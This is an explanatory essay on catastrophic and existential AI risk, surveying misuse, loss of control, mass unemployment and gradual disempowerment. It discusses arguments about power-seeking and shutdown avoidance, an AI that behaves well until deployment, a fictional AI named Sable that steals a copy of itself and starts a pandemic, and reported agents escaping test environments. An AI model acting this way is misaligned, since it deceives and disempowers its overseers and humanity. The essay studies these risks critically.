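# Catastrophic and existential risks from AI, including mass unemployment and misuse

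## What counts as a catastrophe, and how AI might cause one

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms ranging from a chatbot's bad medical advice to, in the worst case researchers discuss, human extinction. The study of catastrophic and existential risk covers the most severe of these harms and focuses mainly on three worries. People might use AI to attack others, for example with an engineered virus (misuse). AI systems might act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who could not stop or correct them (loss of control). Machines might take over most paid work (mass unemployment). The third differs from the other two because losing a job rarely kills anyone, and people in the field disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

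In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to rank as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. No leader from Meta had signed. The statement is good evidence that prominent people took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't explain how extinction would come about or give a probability.

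Earlier chatbots mostly answered questions, but in late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as writing and running programs. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for preventing misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want, are still imperfect.

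### Death tolls and permanence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, as would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

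Bostrom's and Ord's wordings differ in one case that matters for AI. A machine that replaced humanity would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so on a literal reading of Bostrom's first clause, the resulting human extinction might not count as annihilation. Ord's wording centres on humanity, though a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear that he does not mean to deny value to other animals or to successors of *Homo sapiens*. In most writing on AI, existential risk means a risk to humanity.

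Catastrophic risk is the wider category, and it has no precise boundary. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply the term loosely to anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion, and leave cases in between undecided. History includes many global catastrophes by that standard, including the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza and both world wars. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Lawmakers and forecasters use their own thresholds.

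Both definitions can include economic disasters. Bostrom and Cirkovic list economic collapse as a possible catastrophe, and a slump could meet their dollar figure without killing anyone directly.

A disaster that kills 10 million people is terrible, but permanent disasters are singled out partly because humanity can't recover from them. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover. Societies also usually improve their safety rules after an accident, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to apply the lesson. Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that precautions have to be taken before such a disaster happens.

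The last consideration is how a catastrophe affects future generations. Ord puts humanity's age at about 200,000 years and notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more. A disaster that kills everyone may cause only a few more deaths than one that kills almost everyone, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. How much worse that makes it depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, a question Bostrom and Cirkovic grant is controversial. A reader who gives future people no weight can still care about permanence, because people alive now would have to live with conditions that could not be reversed.

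Mass unemployment is an existential risk only if it causes people to lose something they can never regain. A depression that puts hundreds of millions of people out of work and then ends, without such a loss, is at most a catastrophe.

### Four sources of danger, and where job loss fits

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause.

Malicious use means intentionally using AI to cause harm. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The fear is that AI will give groups with similar motives more of the skill they need for mass killing. Malicious use also includes governments using AI for surveillance and censorship to make their own power irreversible.

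In an AI race, competition pushes everyone toward an outcome that no one wants. In the paper's hypothetical story, generals hand retaliation over to AI systems because they fear that a rival's machines will react faster than their own officers. One system then mistakes a false alarm for an attack, and the automated responses escalate before anyone can work out what happened. Companies face a milder version of the same pressure when they gain more from releasing a product first than from making it the safest.

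Organizational risks are accidents like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which nobody intended. An AI laboratory with a weak safety culture could likewise release a dangerous system by mistake or let thieves copy it. The danger from rogue AIs, the last category, comes from the technology itself. A system could pursue a flawed goal to extremes, drift away from its original goal, seek power or deceive its overseers.

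Hendrycks and colleagues treat mass unemployment as part of the corporate AI race, not as a separate category. They argue that as AI systems become able to do more tasks faster and more cheaply than employees, firms that keep their employees will lose to firms that do not, much as a clothing maker with hand looms would lose to one with industrial looms. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but a human-level agent could by definition do everything a worker does, around the clock and in many copies. If such agents replace human labour, they argue, inequality will rise sharply and individuals will come to depend on whoever owns the systems. They add that even if the unemployed receive an income, people may hand over so many functions to AI that they lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation.

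In this account, the effect on wages is only a step toward the feared outcome, which is dependence on AI. Because the paper treats job loss as part of the AI race, it recommends remedies for the race: safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Someone who started from the labour market would more likely have turned first to incomes, taxes and retraining.

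Other taxonomies divide the risks differently. Chin reviews many of them and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Chin's own list has six categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Unemployment is again not a category. It appears only as an illustration of a first-order effect of automation, with political instability and the breakdown of society as possible second-order effects. Both schemes leave open that job loss could lead to catastrophe, but they treat it as a link in a longer chain, and the strength of the later links needs evidence.

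### One blow or slow weakening

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways the damage could unfold over time. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until an event that a more resilient society might have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

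The standard example of the decisive pattern is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) given the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system gets rid of people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it takes the matter and energy it needs. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing around it is strong enough to stop it. Kasirzadeh also recounts an older variant, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, seizes the Earth's resources to build computers to work on the proof.

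Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pattern with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared because AI systems also maintain and improve themselves. Political obstacles and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes have hindered a universal basic income. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and hackers can break in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts crash markets that were already fragile, riots follow, distrusted governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

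In this scenario, unemployment is one of several reasons why a blackout that might have caused a month of hardship becomes unrecoverable. Unemployment neither starts the final crisis nor finishes it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can go global within weeks, but societies recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires a collapse from which they don't. In the 2040 story, such a collapse is more asserted than explained. The hypothesis is more convincing as an account of catastrophic risk, a weaker reading that Kasirzadeh also allows.

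Some writers also describe the possibility of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces their contributions, without any final shock.

### Extinction, or "the effect on jobs"

The two worries came up together at a US Senate hearing on AI. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and described that effect as his own biggest nightmare.

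Altman did not correct him. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he answered the question about employment by saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a tool that did "tasks, not jobs". He said it would automate some jobs away entirely, but better ones would follow, and that softening the transition would take "mostly action by government" (also reported by CNN, 2023). A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) noted that the senators seemed to go along with his optimistic view of jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that he had yet to say what it was. Altman then said he feared the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did not mention extinction. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety listed him among the signatories of its statement.

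Hendrix's transcript and CNN's photo caption both date the hearing to 16 May, so the July 2023 date in a later blog post by jesswhittles, *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, is a mistake.

In the same post, jesswhittles says people all over Twitter mocked Blumenthal's remark, "quite reasonably", but partly defends him. If AI replaced almost all human work, jesswhittles argues, people might become so irrelevant to the economy that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. The post concedes that this argument rests on large assumptions, namely that AI will do most cognitive work better than people, that firms will actually automate most valuable work, and that humans will fail to keep high-level control. Marcus had made the first part of the case at the hearing. He said that new technologies had always brought new jobs but that past performance guaranteed nothing,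 and that general AI would one day replace a large fraction of human work, perhaps in fifty years.

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, so it leaves out people who have given up looking. If five out of 100 people in this group are jobless, the rate is 5%. If three of those five stop looking, the rate falls to about 2%, although no one has found work. A society in which millions of people had stopped looking for work could therefore still have a low unemployment rate.

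The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. It can fall while everyone still has a job, if profits grow faster than pay. It is arguably more relevant than employment to the fear that people will come to depend on the owners of AI, though its level depends on how statisticians treat items such as self-employed income.

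### Why the evidence differs by route

Analysts can estimate the probability of some catastrophes fairly well from data. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of asteroid impacts, where craters record past impacts and telescopes count the objects still out there. There is no comparable method for estimating the chance of a serious biological attack within ten years, or of a global tyranny within the century, so analysts have to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic think it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only the measurable risks, because that would leave out some of the largest.

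The routes from AI to catastrophe differ in how much data we have on them, and job loss has the most. Governments publish employment figures, historians can study earlier slumps, and economists can model machines taking over one task after another. But all the real figures come from societies in which most people's work was still worth paying for.

Researchers can study misuse experimentally by giving volunteers a task that resembles part of an attack, letting some use AI and the rest only web search, and measuring the difference, known as uplift. Investigators also record real crimes involving AI. But it is hard to infer the risk of millions of deaths from a laboratory exercise or a single break-in.

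The case for loss of control relies most heavily on argument, because the systems people fear most do not exist yet. Experimenters can test whether present systems disobey or deceive in staged situations, but they must then argue that the behaviour would carry over to more capable systems outside the laboratory. There can be no past cases of an existential outcome by any route to count, which is why so much of the discussion relies on asking experts for their odds.

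## The argument that AI systems could escape human control

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Almost any advanced system that pursues a goal, he wrote, will tend to improve itself, guard its goal against changes, protect itself from damage and acquire resources, because all of these help it achieve the goal. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

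### Why a harmless goal might not be safe

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the reasoning into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal might be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one island.

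The thesis counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Greater intelligence will make it better at losing, and it won't start trying to win, even after it learns what people mean by "good". But the thesis only concerns what is possible, and Carlsmith points out that high intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems companies actually build.

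The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for so many final goals. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A machine that calculates the digits of pi has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep using resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count, as long as doing so had no drawback and it had no better use for the resources.

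Bostrom attached conditions to his argument that popular versions often omit. An agent with poor technology may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them, and one with equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. The argument that an AI would acquire resources without limit is strongest for a single superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

Neither thesis implies a disaster by itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies two further steps. The first is that developers cannot be confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would be dangerous to people, for instance because it would succeed in taking power from them or use its power for a goal that is terrible for them.

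### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the effects of gaining power over people accurately enough to use the results in their planning.

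| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
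| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He has doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised tools could do most of the work without any planning agent. On the third, he thinks training visible power-seeking out of a system might not be very hard, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems. But a system might behave well only until its release, and competition might lead companies to deploy systems they have doubts about. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of disempowering everyone.

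The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without revising the six figures. He had already reported that optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The third and fifth premises have the lowest probabilities, at 40% each, so raising them can increase the result the most. Someone who puts both at 80% gets 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 21%. Someone who puts both at 20% gets 1.3%. A reader who looks at the AI agents of 2026 and raises only the first premise, to 95%, gets 7.5%. Fast progress in AI matters less to this calculation than the difficulty of alignment and the chance of containing a system that goes wrong.

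One objection to this method is that a long chain of premises makes a risk look smaller than it is. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls this error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that both are true is 25%. If they are either both true or both false, that chance is 50%.

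Carlsmith's figures already assume that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying them is correct. But forecasters may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the next one. The fifth premise, for example, has to be judged in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and early warnings have failed to prevent it. A forecaster who still has today's world in mind will set the figure too low. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%.

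The conclusion could also come true when a premise is false, for example if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith accepts this and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He answers the other complaints by arguing that a short argument can hide steps that also have to go wrong. He reran the estimate with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits this is a weak check, since he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

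### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a machine better than every human at almost every mental task, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the argument that AI systems could escape human control. The argument begins with the observation that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Training for success also produces systems that behave as if they want things, in the way that a chess engine defends its queen as if it wants to win.

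The next step in the argument is that training doesn't determine an AI's goals ("You Don't Get What You Train For", *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website). Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with strange goals that become apparent only in new circumstances. It would also have little reason to keep people around, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem" (*Resources for Chapter 5*). Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity in a fight with such an AI to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

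Yudkowsky and Soares treat the last four of Carlsmith's six premises as close to certain once someone builds a superintelligence with current methods. They expect that someone will eventually do so unless governments stop it, although they give no date. Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the same four premises multiply to about 10%, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that such systems will be built. Some of it arises because superintelligence is a more extreme capability than Carlsmith's report requires. But Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, and six premises would have to average about 99.9% each to produce that figure.

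Their confidence depends heavily on the claim that alignment is "A Cursed Problem", the chapter title in *Resources for Chapter 10*. They compare it to building space probes, whose faults may appear only after launch, and nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react. They also compare it to computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for every weakness. Engineers can test safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and methods that worked on those may fail on the first system powerful enough to do so.

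Kraus replies that the same comparisons can be used to support the opposite conclusion. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and change course. Nuclear weapons grew out of explosives, while AI has so far grown mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants. More importantly, he objects that the book doesn't explain why there should be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems too strong to stop. Each generation can help make the next one safe if capability rises in small steps, but methods developed on weaker systems may fail without warning if it jumps, and analogies can't establish which will happen.

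### Would an agent take the power it could use?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes an earlier step. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. For the argument for catastrophe to work, many kinds of agent would have to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough to show that power is useful, or even that AI agents will seek some of it.

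The usual reply is that AI systems will lack such scruples because training goes wrong. Thorstad agrees that training sometimes goes wrong. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But even a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, and he finds no example close to the degree of misalignment needed for catastrophe.

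He adds that language models understand moral instructions far better than those simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and explained why.

This exchange is weak evidence because a dangerous system could have given the same answer. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system can understand what people want without acting on it, and Thorstad grants that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plans. Tests of what models do when they have an opportunity to misbehave provide more direct evidence. His argument is stronger when he says that putting a bucket on a simulated agent's head is far from a takeover.

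Some researchers have tried to prove the tendency mathematically. The best-known attempt, which Thorstad examines at length, is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* if it follows the best plan. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, leaves only future rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

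By this definition, states that leave more options open tend to have more power. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three places there, and each of these four endings has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest one only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a sufficiently patient agent would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link between the two. He also argues that designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. In that case, either the danger has an easy fix, or counting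 states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

His third and most damaging objection is that shuffling rewards leaves out how an agent came to have its values. Many possible sets of values favour robbing an old lady, but someone who helps her across the street didn't get their values merely by luck. Training also makes some goals more likely than others, so counting all possible goals doesn't give the probability of any of them. Training might still favour power-seeking, but someone would have to show that separately.

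Tarsney, responding to earlier work by Thorstad, defends part of the idea. He treats an agent's final goals as random, because we don't know them, and shows that power is a convergent goal under several definitions. He also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Whether a laboratory or a newspaper is more useful, for example, depends on what the agent is trying to do. Convergence better predicts the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also tests the thesis with decision theory, and by Tarsney's account he finds some convergent goals but doesn't count power among them.

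### From capability to control

Instrumental convergence is thus most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that are already close to overwhelming power, and the argument still needs an account of how an agent would get there. Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". In the book's main story, an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Better security at the company or the laboratories could have stopped it, as could other AI models monitoring its messages. The story also assumes that Sable's developers do no real safety testing. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, but proving theorems doesn't give a system control of laboratories or power grids.

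Kraus also suggests that a hostile superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if nobody knows how to align these agents, they may cooperate with each other and exclude people. This is an example of correlated premises, because the harder alignment is, the less people can rely on AI to defend them.

Carlsmith argues that intelligence does not guarantee power, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He describes how an AI system might gain power by paying, persuading or threatening people, influencing politics, developing technology and coordinating with copies of itself. He also expects people to contain many failures and respond with recalls, laws or even bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These efforts could fail if capabilities rose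 too quickly, if careful developers lost out to reckless ones, or if a system behaved well for years until resisting human control was worth the risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four questions that stories of AI-caused extinction often run together: what an AI system can do, how much influence it has, whether prevention fails, and whether the result is irreversible. Evidence on one isn't evidence on the next. For example, a mediocre system may have more influence than one with excellent test scores if important institutions depend on it. Anyone predicting extinction also has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all die.

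Their October 2026 analysis finds no universal sequence from capability to existential harm. A single action could start a chain of failures that continues without any AI. Misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions perfectly, and people could lose their influence gradually without any disaster. They express the total risk as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where E is a permanent outcome such as extinction, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if the catastrophe happens. They supply no numbers. As an invented example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss give 1%, and a 2% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe would bring the total to 3%. Better recovery plans would reduce the first part and might do nothing about the second.

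### Reasoning ahead of the evidence

Argument alone can refute the claim that a harmless goal guarantees a harmless machine, because one coherent counterexample is enough, and Bostrom's pi calculator is one. Argument can also show where people disagree, as the arithmetic with the six premises does, but it can't supply the probabilities. The 40% for the difficulty of alignment is Carlsmith's own judgement, and he warns that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong and that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

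*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example. It counted the mathematical proofs as support for the theory, which seems to give them too much weight given Thorstad's objections. Its assessment of the empirical evidence came before more recent experiments, and before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

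Researchers cannot run experiments on extinction, but Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they can stop it once detected, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. The first two measures are relevant to whether people could contain a misaligned system, which is one of the two questions that most affect Carlsmith's overall estimate.

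## The argument that lost jobs could become lost power

People could also lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve ordinary people partly because they depend on those people for work, taxes, soldiers and consent. If AI supplies these instead, one reason for serving people disappears. The process they describe doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability or a machine that seeks power.

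Mass unemployment could end in three different ways. People might suffer years of hardship but keep enough political power to end it. A small group might use its control of AI to gain power over everyone else. Or all people might lose control, including the owners of AI companies and heads of government.

Either loss of power could be existential if it were permanent, unlike hardship that ends. Sienicki and Sienicki count everyone's loss of power as existential only if people permanently lose any realistic way to regain their influence. More automation doesn't show that this has happened, because people often delegate decisions but keep the ability to change the rules.

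### What people gain from being needed

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also influence it just by being needed, and that this influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human labour.

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because the customer's own work is worth something. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and on the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of spending money, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Strikes would also lose their force, because an industry could use machines if people refused to work in it.

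Competition and the law would both push firms to replace people with AI. Employers have to pay workers a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but face few similar costs for AI. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would make firms even more dependent on it.

People might still grow richer for a long time, through investments or state payments, while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because selling to people is no longer profitable.

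David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the dangerous phase would probably come late. People might enjoy luxury apartments for years, until the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem criminally wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

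Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police. A government that taxes wages benefits when its citizens are educated and productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, so a ruler can't treat them or their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Taxes on AI profits, autonomous weapons and surveillance that detects protests early would make rulers less dependent on the public. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

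The argument about culture is that AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep an anti-human ideology alive for longer than it would otherwise last. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney" as an early example of a pattern spreading through AI systems. Sydney was a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is modest evidence, since Sydney did little harm and companies now usually train their public chatbots not to behave that way.

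Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, government and culture can damage one another as well as correct one another. A healthy government might correct a failing economy, and a healthy culture might correct a bad government. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes, and companies that gain from replacing workers could do the same.

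Replacing lost wages can also weaken people's political power. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on the state for money and it no longer needs their taxes.

The historical part of this argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that people would lose their rights once governments stopped needing them. Wealthy democracies look after many people who will never work again, which economic need alone doesn't explain. But they do so while most adults of working age still have jobs and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that gradual accounts such as this one and Kasirzadeh's also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A society in serious disorder might struggle to keep building chips and data centres.

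### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the argument about governments more specific by comparing AI to oil. They write that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A state that depends on its citizens' productivity for revenue has reason to build schools, roads and fair courts. If its money came from AI, those investments would no longer bring a return. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

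The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It's a weak example, because minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue for a government, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

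Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

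Oman shows that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still look after them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but aren't reassured, because a ruler can return to repression, and because AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

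Norway did even better. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. But Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

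Drago and Laine treat Norway as an exception that few countries can copy. Their evidence can be read more hopefully, at least for democracies, because the outcome depends on the quality of a country's institutions before the money arrives. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has held elections for more than two centuries, but China, the other leading AI power, has no such protection.

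AI also differs from oil in ways that make the problem worse. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they know the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it won't run out.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a shift toward a similar reliance on revenue from AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun. The measure can show that a government depends less on its people, but not whether it neglects them, since Norway relies heavily on oil and still provides for its people.

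### When unemployment and extinction are one problem

Grace (2026) makes a broader argument in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*. If people build AI agents that do everything better than humans, let them act independently, and fail to give them the right goals, the agents might kill everyone. But they could also get their way as people usually do, by earning money, investing it, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Humans would gradually lose at all of these. Grace sees unemployment as only the most visible sign of that loss, because she finds it implausible that people too incompetent to employ would still do well at political strategy.

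She concedes that if people lost only their jobs, the result would "merely be an excruciating upheaval on a massive scale" and probably wouldn't signal extinction. She also accepts that AI could cause unemployment without extinction if it cared about people in the right way, and that a very capable system could attack and wipe people out before they lost their jobs.

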